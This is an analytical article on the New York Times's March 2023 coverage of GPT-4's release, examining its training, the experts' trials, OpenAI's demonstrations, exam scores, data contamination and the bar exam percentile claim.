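# Cade Metz's coverage of GPT-4's release and its flaws (March 2023)

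## The launch of GPT-4 and the two New York Times articles

GPT-4 is a language model, a computer system that generates text. The San Francisco company OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023 as the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, the chatbot the company had introduced four months earlier. The New York Times covered the release in two articles. Cade Metz wrote the launch-day news story, "OpenAI Plans to Up the Ante in Tech's A.I. Race". "10 Ways GPT-4 Is Impressive but Still Flawed", an illustrated guide by Metz and Collins, described the model's strengths and faults one at a time.

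Metz, a technology correspondent at the Times, covers subjects including artificial intelligence, driverless cars and robotics. He worked at The Register and then Wired before joining the paper, according to the Computer History Museum's *Cade Metz*, and he wrote the book *Genius Makers*. Keith Collins, a programmer and data journalist, turned GPT-4's answers into graphics for the guide. He joined the paper's business desk in 2017 and later moved to its graphics desk, as Roush reported in *Collins returns to NY Times biz news desk* (2025).

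The NZ Herald republished the news story, and The Irish Times republished the guide under a slightly different title, *Ten ways ChatGPT-4 is impressive if still flawed*. Other wording may have changed too. The Irish Times copy also lacks Collins's graphics, so readers are told that the computer scientist Oren Etzioni laughed at a joke they can't see, and Metz and Collins discuss the answer to a puzzle that is missing from the text.

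### How a language model learns

GPT-4 is a neural network, a mathematical system that learns skills from data instead of following a programmer's rules. In the news story, Metz pointed out that the same technology lets Siri recognise speech and self-driving cars detect pedestrians. Around 2018, he wrote, companies such as Google and OpenAI began to build large language models, which are neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of text, including books, Wikipedia articles, chat logs and other text from the internet.

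The training has two stages. In the first, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. The training program then compares these probabilities with the actual next word and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers so that the right word would have scored higher. Repeating this over a large part of the internet produces a system that can continue almost any text plausibly. According to its launch announcement, *GPT-4*, OpenAI used public data and data it had licensed. The collection contained both right and wrong solutions to maths problems, and statements that contradicted each other. After this stage alone, the system may continue a question in all sorts of ways, many of them far from what the user wanted.

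The second stage steers the model towards useful answers. People rate its responses, and a technique called reinforcement learning adjusts the network to produce more of what they rated highly. Luke Metz, an OpenAI researcher who shares the reporter's surname, told the Times that people rate "which stuff they like to see" and which they don't. The news story doesn't mention that OpenAI also had GPT-4 itself grade responses to safety-related requests, and rewarded the model for refusing the requests it was supposed to refuse.

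OpenAI wrote that GPT-4's abilities seem to come mainly from the first stage of training, in which it learns from data. It added that the second stage, which uses ratings, does not improve exam results and would lower them if the company took no care to prevent it. Metz's word for the second stage, "refined", is about right. He reported that GPT-4 had learned from significantly more data than GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, but OpenAI's executives would not tell him how much more. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said only that the data was "internet scale".

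Two weaknesses follow fairly directly from this way of learning. One is hallucination, in which a model states false or invented content as fact. Predicting the next word rewards text that looks like what people write, and a made-up web address can look exactly like a real one. Both articles report that GPT-4, when asked for websites on the latest cancer research, sometimes produced addresses that did not exist. Human raters can discourage such errors by marking down answers they recognise as false, but they do not catch everything.

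The other weakness is the training cutoff, the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. GPT-4's cutoff was September 2021, so at release it had almost no information about the previous eighteen months. It also does not learn from its conversations. Neither article, as syndicated, gives the September 2021 date. The guide mentions that training finished "in August", meaning August 2022, but a model can finish training long after its data stops. A reader who took August 2022 as the limit of GPT-4's knowledge would have been wrong by almost a year.

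### What OpenAI released

OpenAI had around 375 employees in March 2023 and billions of dollars from Microsoft and other investors. It offered GPT-4 to the public through ChatGPT Plus, a subscription that cost $20 a month. Free accounts did not change, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, and even subscribers could send only a limited number of messages. OpenAI expected to be "severely capacity constrained", and Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, told Metz that the company might curtail access if traffic grew too heavy. The message limit was still in place in July 2023, when OpenAI doubled it to 40 messages every three hours.

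Businesses and software developers could also buy access to build GPT-4 into their own products. The news story describes these sales as beginning on launch day, but according to OpenAI, developers had to join a waitlist, and the company planned to invite only some of them at first. OpenAI charged 3 cents per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) for text a developer sent to the model and 6 cents per thousand for text the model returned.

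Some people had been using GPT-4 for weeks without knowing it. In February, Microsoft had launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine for a limited number of users, and it now emerged that the chatbot ran on GPT-4. Metz mentioned this in one sentence, while the technology site BGR put it in a headline, *OpenAI announces GPT-4, which was powering Bing the whole time* (2023).

GPT-4 could take an image as input and describe it or answer questions about it, but OpenAI did not release this feature in March. Executives told Metz that they were unsure how people might misuse it. In its announcement, the company instead said that it was working with a single partner to prepare the feature for wider use. The guide names a company already building on it, Be My Eyes, and describes GPT-4 suggesting meals based on a photograph of the inside of a fridge. Subscribers had to wait until 25 September 2023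 to try that themselves, when OpenAI began to roll out image input and recommended showing ChatGPT the contents of your fridge.

On 14 March, most readers of the Times could not check what they read about GPT-4 without paying, and only a small group could check the claims about images. ChatGPT users without a subscription did not get a model of similar ability until May 2024, with GPT-4's successor, GPT-4o.

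### The news story

Metz framed the release as a move in a contest between companies. Google and Meta were working on their own chatbots, and he wrote that many industry leaders considered the technology as important as the web browser had been in the early 1990s. Other reporters saw the release the same way that afternoon, including Guzman (2023), who called it "the latest salvo" in *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4*.

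The story then turns to customers. Morgan Stanley Wealth Management was building a system to find information in company documents and give it to financial advisers in conversational prose. Khan Academy, the online education company, was building an automated tutor. Metz expected the technology to spread into business software and online shopping.

Metz was mostly cautious about jobs. He wrote that these systems tend to complement skilled workers and cannot replace doctors, lawyers or accountants, because experts still have to spot the mistakes. He was bolder in writing that they could soon replace some paralegals, and that "many AI experts" believed they would replace people who moderate content on the internet. The story names none of these experts. The only named person who discusses jobs is Brockman, who as OpenAI's president had good reason to take a favorable view. He expected some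 jobs to go and others to appear, with the net effect that "the productivity of the experts goes up".

Metz raised GPT-4's flaws early and kept returning to them. It did better than most people on standardised tests but could still get basic arithmetic wrong, and it invented facts without warning. It could write a joke but, in Etzioni's opinion, had no grasp of what makes one funny. Metz also warned that asking such a chatbot to playact may lead it into behaviour its makers tried to prevent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had "certainly" not solved reasoning or intelligence, but then called GPT-4 a big step forward.

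The NZ Herald copy shows that Metz interviewed OpenAI's leaders and that Brockman demonstrated the image feature for him with a picture from the Hubble Space Telescope. Of the six people Metz quoted or paraphrased by name, four worked at OpenAI: Altman, Brockman, Murati and Luke Metz. A fifth, Sal Khan, ran Khan Academy, which was a customer. Only Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, a research laboratory in Seattle, had no evident stake in the product. Relying on the company is normal for a launch-day story, since it has the information and everybody else has had little time to form a view. But it made the news story on its own a weak check on OpenAI.

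### The guide

The guide was the stronger check, at least in design. According to its summary line, Metz asked experts to use GPT-4 and Collins visualised the results. OpenAI conceded that the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 "can be subtle" in casual conversation and appears only when a task is complex enough. A specialist such as a cardiologist can set such a task and tell whether the answer is right.

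The result is a list of ten short items, each under a heading that makes a claim about the model. Most contain an example, and the examples come from quite different places:

| Heading in the guide | Who supplied the example |
|---|---|
| It has learned to be more precise | Chris Nicholson, AI expert and venture capitalist |
| It has improved its accuracy | Oren Etzioni |
| It can describe images with impressive detail | Greg Brockman of OpenAI |
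| It has added serious expertise | Anil Gehi, cardiologist |
| It can give editors a run for their money | Nobody named; Etzioni comments |
| It is developing a sense of humor. Sort of | Oren Etzioni |
| It can reason – up to a point | Oren Etzioni; Sam Altman of OpenAI comments |
| It can ace standardised tests | OpenAI's scores; Brockman demonstrates |
| It is not good at discussing the future | Oren Etzioni |
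| And it is still hallucinating | Nobody named |

The guide's "experts" are Etzioni, Nicholson and Gehi. Etzioni supplied the example in four items and commented in a fifth, while Nicholson and Gehi had one item each. Two more items rely on OpenAI's own demonstrations and test scores. In the remaining two, on summarising articles and on hallucination, the guide does not identify who ran the test. The news story includes both tests, so Metz may well have run them himself, but that is a guess.

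The format also has a drawback. A heading like "It has added serious expertise" makes a general claim, but the text beneath it describes one doctor's experience on one evening. Metz and Collins partly acknowledged this, warning, for instance, that users should not expect such medical skill every time. But they did not report how many questions each expert had asked or how they had chosen the examples they published.

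### Did the experts have access before the release?

The two articles don't make this clear. The guide dates the trials only as "a recent evening" or "a recent afternoon" and doesn't explain how the experts got to use the model.

The timing makes early access likely. The Japan Times had republished the guide by the end of 15 March in Tokyo, which was 11 a.m. in New York. If Gehi had waited for the public release, the only evening available to him was that of 14 March, and it would be odd to call the previous night "a recent evening". The news story also suggests early access. *OpenAI announces GPT4* (2023), which O'Toole posted to the American Dialect Society's mailing list at 23:41 UTC on launch day, early evening in New York, included the story's headline and its passage about cancer websites that did not exist. Someone had therefore tried GPT-4 on that question, and Metz had written up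 the result, within hours of the release at the latest.

Early access was also clearly possible. Morgan Stanley, Khan Academy and Be My Eyes were all working with GPT-4 before the public could use it, and according to a caption in the NZ Herald, a Times photographer photographed OpenAI's four senior executives at the company's headquarters on 13 March, the day before the release.

At least some of the experts probably had access to GPT-4 before its release, but this evidence doesn't prove it. They could have tried the model in a hurry on the first day, or even used it through Bing, although the guide never mentions Bing and compares GPT-4 throughout with the previous version of ChatGPT. Neither article shows whether OpenAI arranged early access, or on what terms.

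### GPT-4's withdrawal

Nobody can now settle such questions by returning to GPT-4 in ChatGPT, because OpenAI replaced it there with GPT-4o on 30 April 2025. OpenAI had announced the change on 10 April, and TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4* confirmed it afterwards.

Developers kept access for longer. OpenAI had originally promised to support the March 2023 version for only three months, but it remained available until 26 March 2026, according to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of model shutdowns. OpenAI removed GPT-4 itself, in the updated version of June 2023, from the developer service on 23 October 2026, the date set in the same list. By November, GPT-4 no longer appeared among the upcoming shutdowns. OpenAI sometimes lets a developer pay for dedicated capacity to keep a retired model running. Everyone else can examine GPT-4 only through the answers that people recorded while it was available.

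## What outside experts found when they tried GPT-4

Nicholson, Etzioni and Gehi ran six of the guide's trials, and unnamed testers ran two more. The table lists all eight as they appear in The Irish Times.

| Tester | Request | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicholson | A syllabus for basic Spanish | Detailed and well organised | More general, less helpful |
| Etzioni | How are Oren and Eli Etzioni related? | Correct, but gave Oren an outdated job | Always wrong |
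| Etzioni | "A novel joke about the singer Madonna" | Made him laugh | Slightly less funny in general |
| Etzioni | A puzzle involving a doorway | Overlooked the doorway's height | Slightly better |
| Etzioni | Important problems for language research over the next decade | No entirely new ideas | Not reported |
| Gehi | How to treat a patient he had seen the day before | Matched the actual treatment | Not reported |
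| Not named | Summarise a Times article, then find a planted sentence | Correct "almost every time" | Not reported |
| Not named | Websites on the latest cancer research | Some addresses that did not exist | Not reported |

Nicholson told both models that he spoke English and knew no Spanish. Both gave him a syllabus, but GPT-4's was fuller, with a range of techniques for learning and remembering words. He concluded that GPT-4 had "broken through the precision barrier" and that its facts were "very often right". He could fairly judge which syllabus was more precise by comparing them, but an afternoon with a chatbot is weak evidence of how often its facts are right. No one followed the two courses to see which taught more Spanish.

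### The doorway puzzle and the limits of one answer

The puzzle was the only trial in which the older model, GPT-3.5, did better. The puzzle's text is missing from the syndicated guide, but the commentary explains the mistake. GPT-4's answer seemed reasonable but left out the height of the doorway, which might stop a tank or a car from getting through. GPT-3.5's answer took both height and width into account.

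It would be easy to read too much into this. A chatbot picks among likely next words partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer on a second try. Perhaps GPT-4 would have mentioned the height if Etzioni had asked again. (He may have done. The guide gives one answer.)

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a better comparison of the two models, although it comes from the company itself. Human raters compared answers to 5,214 user prompts without knowing which model had written which, and they preferred GPT-4's answer on 70.2% of the prompts. The guide describes four comparisons involving outside experts: the syllabus, the family question, the jokes and the puzzle. If GPT-4 had a 70.2% chance of winning each one, its chance of winning all four would be 0.702⁴, or about 24%. This is only a rough estimate because the experts' prompts were not a random sample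 of what users ask, but one win for GPT-3.5 is about what a reader should expect even though GPT-4 is clearly better overall.

Such reversals still occur among newer models. *BrainBench* (2026) tests language models on a few common-sense puzzles of each type and reports the share they get right. The thinking version of GPT-5.4 got 47% on questions that depend on a negation or an exception, while the older and smaller GPT-4o Mini got 73%. On questions that invite a naive mistake about physics, a type that roughly covers forgetting the doorway in Etzioni's puzzle, GPT-4o got 40% and Claude Opus 4.6 got 93%. These percentages are rough because there are only a few puzzles of each type, but they are still better evidence of how well a model handles a type of puzzle than Etzioni's single puzzle is.

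Altman told the Times that GPT-4 could reason "a little bit". *GPT-4 Can’t Reason* (2023), a paper published that August, concluded from 21 problems that it was "utterly incapable of reasoning". That verdict is far too strong for the evidence. A set of failures shows that a model's reasoning is unreliable. To show that GPT-4 can't reason at all, the paper would also have to explain how it solved other problems without reasoning. Its author concedes that GPT-4 shows "occasional flashes of analytical brilliance".

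A few trials can show that an ability exists or what a failure looks like, but they give little evidence of how often to expect either. Bryan Caplan had given the original ChatGPT a D on his labour economics midterm. When a reader of his blog gave GPT-4 the same exam, it scored 73 out of 100, an A and the equivalent of the fourth-highest score in the class, as Caplan reported in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. *GPT-4 Fails Economics* describes a similar test, in which a reader gave GPT-4 nine questions from a University of Rochester economist's recent final exams and it scored 4 out of 90. Both results can be accurate. If Metz had called one of these economists, the guide might have had an item on GPT-4's grasp of economics, and its heading would have depended on which one he called.

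### Why GPT-4 thought Etzioni still ran the Allen Institute

Oren Etzioni first asked GPT-4 about his relationship to Eli Etzioni. It answered correctly but added that Oren Etzioni "is" the chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI. He had left that job more than five months before the launch, on 30 September 2022, according to the institute's profile of him, *Oren Etzioni*.

The date when GPT-4's training ended may not fully explain the mistake. The guide and OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* both give the date as August 2022, so the model could not have learned that Etzioni left in September. But GeekWire reported on 15 June 2022 that he would step down at the end of September. A model with data up to August would have had about eleven weeks of such news to learn from, and might have added that he was leaving.

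The training cutoff explains the error better. It was September 2021, about nine months before the announcement, so almost all of GPT-4's training data about Etzioni came from a time when he ran the institute and had announced no plan to leave. According to a footnote in OpenAI's technical report, the data also included a small amount of newer material, so it is possible, though unlikely, that the news was in it.

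Etzioni's question can't show which date matters, because he was chief executive on both. A question about something that changed in early 2022 would have distinguished the two dates, but none of the published trials includes one.

Unlike most hallucinations, this statement had once been true, and the mistake is hard for a user to anticipate. *DecodingTrust* (2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 with questions about events of 2023, which they should usually have declined to answer. GPT-4's refusal rate was 37% higher than GPT-3.5's, although both models still invented some answers. A user could at least tell that those questions were about recent events. Etzioni had asked about a family relationship, which doesn't usually go out of date, and GPT-4 added an outdated fact he hadn't asked for.

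The guide treats the correct part of the answer as a sign that GPT-4 had broader knowledge than GPT-3.5. It probably did, but one fact about one family is weak evidence, and the relationship between two people with the same uncommon surname is easy to guess.

### The Madonna joke

Etzioni seems to hold two opinions about GPT-4's humour. In the guide, the Madonna joke impressed him and made him laugh, but in the news story, as the NZ Herald published it, he said the model "doesn't grasp the nuance of what is funny."

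These are compatible, because a writer who produces twenty jokes and can't tell which one is good may still get a laugh with one of them. The guide says that GPT-4 struggled to write anything beyond formulaic "dad jokes" and was only marginally funnier than its predecessor, so the Madonna joke looks like one of its better efforts. Etzioni could have tested whether GPT-4 grasped what is funny by asking it to rank a set of jokes and comparing its ranking with people's, but neither article describes such a test.

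He had also asked for a *novel* joke. The syndicated guide doesn't mention anyone checking whether this one was new, and it may not have been, since GPT-4 was trained on a large part of the internet, which includes many jokes about Madonna. Both the guide and the news story relied on the same man's judgment, but a reader who saw only the guide would have come away with a somewhat better impression of GPT-4's humor than one who saw only the news story.

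### The cardiologist's patient

Gehi, a cardiologist at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, gave GPT-4 the history of a patient he had seen the day before, including complications after admission to hospital, and asked how he should have treated the patient. "That is exactly how we treated the patient," he said of the reply. GPT-4 gave similarly impressive answers to other scenarios.

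Gehi's test is good evidence that GPT-4 could give expert-level advice on a real and complicated case. GPT-4 could hardly have read about a patient from the day before, and Gehi was well qualified to judge. The test is much weaker evidence of reliability. "Other scenarios" means at least two, and if there were three cases in all, a model that failed on half of such cases would still get all three right one time in eight. Twenty good answers in a row would be far more reassuring, but a model that failed one time in ten would still manage that about 12% of the time.

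Gehi also knew the answer when he wrote the question. A cardiologist who has just treated a patient knows which details matter, and selecting them is part of solving the case. A patient or a junior doctor might leave out the decisive symptom. If GPT-4 had made a plausible mistake, Gehi would have caught it, but most users would not have. Metz and Collins do say that experts still need to judge the model's responses.

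Researchers later tested the same kind of decision under controlled conditions. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, randomly assigned 92 physicians to work on written cases either with GPT-4 and their usual resources or with the usual resources alone. There were five cases, adapted for the trial so that neither the doctors nor GPT-4 could have seen them, and the graders did not know who had written which answer. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average and doctors without it 35.7%. GPT-4 on its own scored 43.7%, about the same as the doctors who used it. (The scoring gave points for every reasonable suggestion, so 43% is not a failing mark.)

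So Gehi's experience was not a one-off. But the trial's graders gave credit for good suggestions and took nothing off for bad ones. GPT-4 tends to write at length, and a long answer that mixed sound and dangerous advice could have scored well. Goh and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, describes a separate trial of 50 physicians that had different results for diagnosis. Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and doctors without it 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. It is still unclear why the doctors gained so little from a tool that outscored them. They may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test either explanation.

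A 2025 study, *Evaluating the Performance and Safety of Large Language Models*, counted bad advice using the records of 50 real patients with type 2 diabetes. It compared treatment plans from GPT-4 and physicians with plans that followed the American guidelines. GPT-4 left out an average of 1.76 necessary drugs per patient, compared with 1.15 for physicians, but added fewer unnecessary drugs (0.40 compared with 0.68). Their overall error rates were broadly similar, and nothing in the study resembles the "perfect answer" that the guide attributes to GPT-4.

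### Summaries and web addresses

A tester asked GPT-4 to summarize a Times article, then added a random sentence to the summary and asked whether the summary was accurate. GPT-4 pointed to the added sentence. The guide says that the summaries were precise and accurate "almost every time", and the news story says "nearly every time". Neither gives the number of attempts, so the success rate could be nineteen out of twenty or four out of five.

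Etzioni called this "an advanced form of intelligence", and Altman described it as "reasoning". The second half of the test, finding the random sentence, sounds easier than that, because the sentence is likely to be about something else and a model can look for what doesn't fit. Changing "rose" to "fell", or swapping two people's names, would have been a harder test and closer to the mistakes that appear in real summaries.

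GPT-4 may also have memorised the article during training. The Times sued OpenAI on 27 December 2023, and one exhibit, *One Hundred Examples of GPT-4 Memorizing Content from The New York Times* (2023), shows the model continuing Times articles from their openings. Given the start of a 2012 article about why Apple makes iPhones abroad, GPT-4 produced several paragraphs that match the original almost word for word. Neither version of the summary test identifies the article, so nobody can tell whether GPT-4 had memorised it. If it dated from 2023, memorisation would have been little help. The tester had supplied the full text, so memorisation would matter less to how useful the summary was than to Etzioni's claim about what the summary revealed.

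The exhibit also calls for some caution. The Times prepared it for a lawsuit, and its hundred successful extractions show that GPT-4 could reproduce articles, but not how often it did. The guide's examples have the same limitation.

In one of the hundred examples, GPT-4 continued a 2020 article about giant hornets in Washington State nearly verbatim for several paragraphs, up to the words "On a cold morning in early December". The real article then has a man step onto his porch and find a dead hornet, while GPT-4's version has two dozen scientists meet in an office building in Olympia. The recalled text and the text that departs from it read equally well, and nothing marks where the change happens.

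The coverage also gives no count of the invented web addresses. The guide says that GPT-4 gave them "sometimes", and the news story says that it "might give several". Measured rates of hallucination belong with OpenAI's own warnings. But a small trial is quite useful here, because it shows readers a failure they can check by clicking on a link, whereas an invented drug dose is much harder to spot.

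GPT-4's data was eighteen months old, and some web pages disappear in that time, so an address that leads nowhere may have been invented or may have worked in 2021. Neither article explains how the tester told the two apart. I would guess that most were invented, since later users often ran into invented addresses, but the articles alone don't establish this.

### Predictions and new ideas

Etzioni's last question was "What are the important problems to solve in NLP research over the next decade?" NLP, or natural language processing, is the field that produced ChatGPT. In its answer, GPT-4 "could not formulate entirely new ideas" and seemed to repeat what others had said.

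Etzioni's test is slightly unfair. He asked for important problems, and researchers have already identified most of the important problems in their field. A professor asked the same question by a student would probably give a fairly conventional list. The guide lists the result under "It is not good at discussing the future", and the news story goes further, describing GPT-4 as "far less adept if asked about events that have not yet happened". Predicting events and having research ideas are different skills, and Etzioni's question tests only the second.

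Metz's statement about predictions held up. For *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities* (2023), Schoenegger and Park entered GPT-4 in a forecasting tournament that ran on the website Metaculus from July to October 2023. They analysed its answers to 23 yes-or-no questions, such as whether India's Chandrayaan-3 mission would land a rover on the moon. For each question they calculated a Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores 0.04, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

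GPT-4 averaged 0.20, and the median forecast of the human participants averaged 0.07. With only 23 questions, GPT-4's result was statistically indistinguishable from always saying 50%. The human median was closer to the truth on 18 of the 23. This was a demanding comparison, since the median of a few dozen forecasters usually beats most of the individuals in it. The people could also follow the news, while GPT-4 had to rely on old data and the background supplied with each question. For some questions that background included the crowd's own forecast, but GPT-4 did not do significantly better on those.

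The finding soon became outdated. Four months later, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) reported that the combined forecasts of several language models were about as accurate as a human crowd's.

In a GeekWire article during launch week, Etzioni wrote that GPT-4's technology was "light years from being able to design itself" and challenged readers to name a component of GPT-4 that a generative model had designed. He expected later models to overcome arithmetic errors and out-of-date knowledge, but not this limitation in the foreseeable future.

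## OpenAI's demonstrations and exam scores

Metz and Collins relied on OpenAI for their account of how GPT-4 handled images and exams, and Brockman demonstrated both. According to the NZ Herald copy of the news story, he asked GPT-4 to describe the Hubble picture "in painstaking detail". It wrote four paragraphs, which explained a white line across the picture as a "trail from a satellite or shooting star".

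The description can't be right about the shooting star, because shooting stars burn up around 100 kilometres above the ground, while Hubble orbits several hundred kilometres higher and looks away from Earth. Satellites do leave lines on Hubble's pictures. Neither article mentions this small error in a long description.

Brockman's other demonstration used a bar exam question, several paragraphs long, about a man who runs a diesel-truck repair business. In The Irish Times's version of the guide, the answer was "correct but filled with legalese", so Brockman asked for a plain-English version and got one. Metz and Collins don't say who judged the answer correct.

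Two more claims have no stated source. One is that GPT-4 could suggest meals from a photo of the inside of a fridge. That claim almost certainly came from OpenAI or one of its partners, because the public could not yet send GPT-4 pictures. OpenAI also showed image input in a livestream for developers on launch day, according to *GPT-4 Release*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

The other is Metz's statement that GPT-4 could "instantly calculate someone's tax liability". In the same livestream, Brockman had GPT-4 work out a married couple's tax, so this claim probably rests on a company demonstration too. It needed more scrutiny than it got, because calculating tax is largely arithmetic, one of the weaknesses Metz listed in the next paragraph.

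### Who picks the question

A company can test ten pictures before a reporter arrives and then show the one that worked best. Nothing suggests that Brockman did this, but even an honest presenter tends to use an example that has worked before.

Suppose one model describes 95% of pictures well and another only 50%. If the presenter has already tried the picture, both models will probably succeed in the demonstration, and the reporter learns almost nothing about which one is being shown. If the reporter brings the picture, the better model is about twice as likely to succeed, so a success is evidence that it is the one being shown. Gehi's test resembled the second case, because OpenAI could not have prepared for a patient he had seen the day before.

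Outsiders can also publish only their best examples. Anyone who publishes examples can address this by telling readers how much selection there was. *GPT-4 Doesn't Figure Things Out, It Already Knows Them*, an essay based on chats from April 2023, says that its author generally needed one to three tries to get a good example, and changed the question between tries instead of asking the same one again. Neither Times article includes a similar note about Brockman's demonstrations.

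### The guide's scores

Exam scores are stronger evidence than demonstrations, even when the company reports them. OpenAI didn't write the questions, and it published its bad results along with the good ones. For most multiple-choice sections, it obtained two versions of the exam, adjusted its method on one and tested the model once on the other for the final score. Outside contractors with grading experience marked the formal essays, while OpenAI marked the other written answers itself, following official guidelines.

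The guide's figures don't all match those in the technical report OpenAI published at launch. The SAT is an American college admissions test with a maximum score of 1,600. Advanced Placement (AP) exams are college-level exams for high school students, scored from one to five. Codeforces is a website for programming contests.

| Exam | The guide | GPT-4, per OpenAI | GPT-3.5, per OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
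| SAT | 1,300 | 1,410 | 1,260 |
| AP Biology | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| AP Calculus BC | 5 (for "calculus") | 4 | 1 |
| AP Macroeconomics | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| AP Psychology | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| AP Statistics | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| AP US History | 5 (for "history") | 5 | 4 |
| AP World History | 5 (for "history") | 4 | 4 |
| AP English Language | Not mentioned | 2 | 2 |
| AP English Literature | Not mentioned | 2 | 2 |
| Codeforces rating | Not mentioned | 392 | 260 |

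GPT-4 scored 1,410 on the SAT, with 710 for reading and writing and 700 for maths. The guide gives 1,300, which understates its lead over GPT-3.5 as 40 points instead of 150. Other news coverage that week, including BigDATAwire (2023), had the correct total. The cause of the error is unknown, but somebody may have read across the wrong column and added GPT-4's 710 to GPT-3.5's 590 for maths, which makes 1,300.

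The calculus error made GPT-4 look better than it was. Calculus BC was the only AP calculus exam OpenAI reported, and GPT-4 got a four, as Semafor's *Here’s how GPT-4 scored on the GRE, LSAT, AP English* reported. Fortune (2023) made a similar mistake, listing "Math" among the fives. The Irish Times copy of the guide has no correction, though The New York Times may have printed one that never reached the syndicated version.

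Metz and Collins also wrote that earlier versions "did not score nearly as high on most advanced placement tests". OpenAI reported scores on 15 AP exams, and they contradict this. GPT-3.5 got the same score as GPT-4 on six, was one point behind on five, and was far behind on only four: calculus, chemistry, macroeconomics and statistics. In psychology, where the guide credits GPT-4 with a five, GPT-3.5 also got a five.

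The main scores come from a version of GPT-4 that could process the images in exam questions, but ChatGPT Plus subscribers could send only text in March. Without images, GPT-4's score in US History fell to four and its SAT total to 1,400.

### The scores the guide left out

The heading "It can ace standardised tests" would have been harder to defend if the English results had appeared beneath it. GPT-4 scored two out of five on both AP English exams, which put it between the 8th and 22nd percentiles in literature and between the 14th and 44th in language. Fortune mentioned these results in its launch coverage.

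GPT-4's Codeforces rating was below the 5th percentile. Metz and Collins had written that GPT-4 could show expertise in areas "from computer programming to accounting". The rating doesn't refute that, because people who enter programming contests are much better than average at such puzzles, but it does show a limit to that expertise. On another site, GPT-4 solved 31 of 41 easy practice problems and 3 of 45 hard ones. On the AMC 10, a maths contest for school students, it scored 30 out of 150, which is what random guessing would earn on average.

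GPT-4's full exam results are much more uneven than the guide's list, which suggests it would do well on almost any exam. The results also don't follow human ideas of difficulty. GPT-4 did worse in English than in chemistry, which few people would expect of a system that learned from an enormous amount of text.

### Exam questions in the training data

A model may score well on an exam because its training data included the questions. To check for this, OpenAI removed the spaces and symbols from each question, picked three random strings of 50 characters and searched for them in the training data. If it found any of the three, it counted the question as seen. It then scored each exam with and without the seen questions and reported the lower result.

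OpenAI found none of the bar exam questions in GPT-4's training data, but it found 39% of those on the LSAT, the law school admissions test, and 73% of those for AP US History. Excluding these questions from the exams made little difference to most scores, and GPT-4's LSAT score rose from 163 to 169.

The two AP English exams had some of the highest shares of questions matched to the training data, 79% and 92%, but GPT-4 did badly on both. Many of these matches probably came from reading passages, which are often extracts from published books. A match on the passage doesn't mean the question was in the training data, let alone the answer.

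The check could also miss reworded questions, because it searched for exact strings, and it did not cover the much smaller set of data from the second stage of training. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a paper on language models in legal practice, argues that GPT-4 must be assumed to have seen every earlier bar exam question. It also wrongly says that OpenAI's documents don't mention whether the company checked. An appendix to the technical report lists 0% contamination for the bar exam. The general worry about contamination is reasonable, but OpenAI's search is some evidence against it.

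### The bar exam score

The Uniform Bar Exam has two halves, each worth 200 points. One is multiple choice, and the other consists of essays and practical writing tasks. GPT-4 scored 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half, for a total of 298. GPT-3.5 scored a total of 213.

Metz and Collins attributed the result to OpenAI, but outside collaborators ran the exam: the law professors Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito, with two colleagues from the legal AI company Casetext. Casetext had a stake in the outcome because its legal assistant, CoCounsel, ran on GPT-4 (LawNext, 2023). The team's published paper, *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, gives the total score as 297, one point below OpenAI's figure.

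Either total is a comfortable pass. Pass marks range from 260 to 273 in the states that use the exam. Even in Arizona, which has the highest, GPT-4 needed only 115 of the 200 writing points to pass.

### Whether GPT-4 beat 90% of test takers

OpenAI also put GPT-4 at about the 90th percentile, and the guide repeated this as "the top 10 per cent or so of students". A percentile depends on who else took the exam, and OpenAI didn't identify the comparison group. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2023), Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, tried to work out where the figure came from. A journal published the final version of the paper in 2024.

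The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. Illinois used to publish them for its own, similar exam, and its chart for February 2019 puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. In February 2021, 426 of the 710 people who took it in Illinois were repeating it. Repeaters are also much less likely to pass. In Illinois in February 2023, 35% of them passed, compared with 62% of first-time takers.

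Martínez first replaced the February chart with one for July 2018, which lowered GPT-4 to about the 68th percentile. The July group also includes repeat takers, about 23% of the total, so he then estimated how first-time takers score. Nobody publishes that distribution, so he assumed a bell curve with a mean of 287.6, twice the official first-timer average for the multiple-choice half, and inferred its spread from New York's pass mark and pass rate. On this curve, GPT-4 did better than 62% of first-time takers.

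Finally, Martínez removed everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. His figures imply that about 30% of first-time takers fell below it. GPT-4 therefore beat roughly (62 − 30) / (100 − 30), or 46%, of those who passed. Martínez gives 45% in his results and 48% in his abstract.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers, Illinois | 90th | 95th | 69th |
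| July test takers, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers (estimate) | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed (estimate) | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* gave the 48th and 15th percentiles as GPT-4's standing among all first-time takers, but these figures rank it only against those who passed.

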